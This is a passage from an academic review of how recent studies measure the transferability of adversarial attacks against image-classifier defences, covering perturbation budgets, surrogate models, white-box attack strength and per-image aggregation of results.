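Recent studies follow the 2019 advice unevenly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say that untargeted attacks at 16/255 are still the common way to measure transfer, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues uses them. The benchmark includes five defences, but most of its adversarial examples come from an undefended ResNet-50, and its main results don't include white-box attacks on the defences for comparison.

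The benchmark shows how much a defence's test result can depend on the choice of attack. At 16/255, HGD, the denoiser that won the 2017 defence competition, had an error rate of 5.9% under the plain ten-step attack and 97.3% under the generative attack LTP, so a tester who used only the first attack would have thought it nearly immune.

Awad and colleagues (2025) used defended surrogates as well as undefended ones, but they tested with perturbations of 16/255 on models that were trained for 2/255. The 2026 evaluation of MAPE, the cleaning network described in the previous section, comes closer to the guidelines. MAPE's designers used undefended surrogates, a copy of the defended system and white-box attacks, all at the same budget.

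Wang, Zheng and colleagues also follow much of the advice. They use a small budget, defended surrogates and images that all the classifiers label correctly, and they report white-box results for the classifiers. Their white-box attack on classifiers takes only ten steps, but Carlini and colleagues say such attacks may need up to 1,000 to converge. They ran no white-box attack on the diffusion purifiers, because computing gradients through them often takes too much memory.

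They also report each surrogate separately instead of combining the results image by image. Attacks through three adversarially trained surrogates fooled ViT-B on 7.4%, 8.4% and 13.6% of images. An attacker who picked the best of the three for each image would succeed on at least 13.6%, if the most successful surrogate worked on every image the other two did, and on as many as 29.4%, if no two surrogates worked on the same image.
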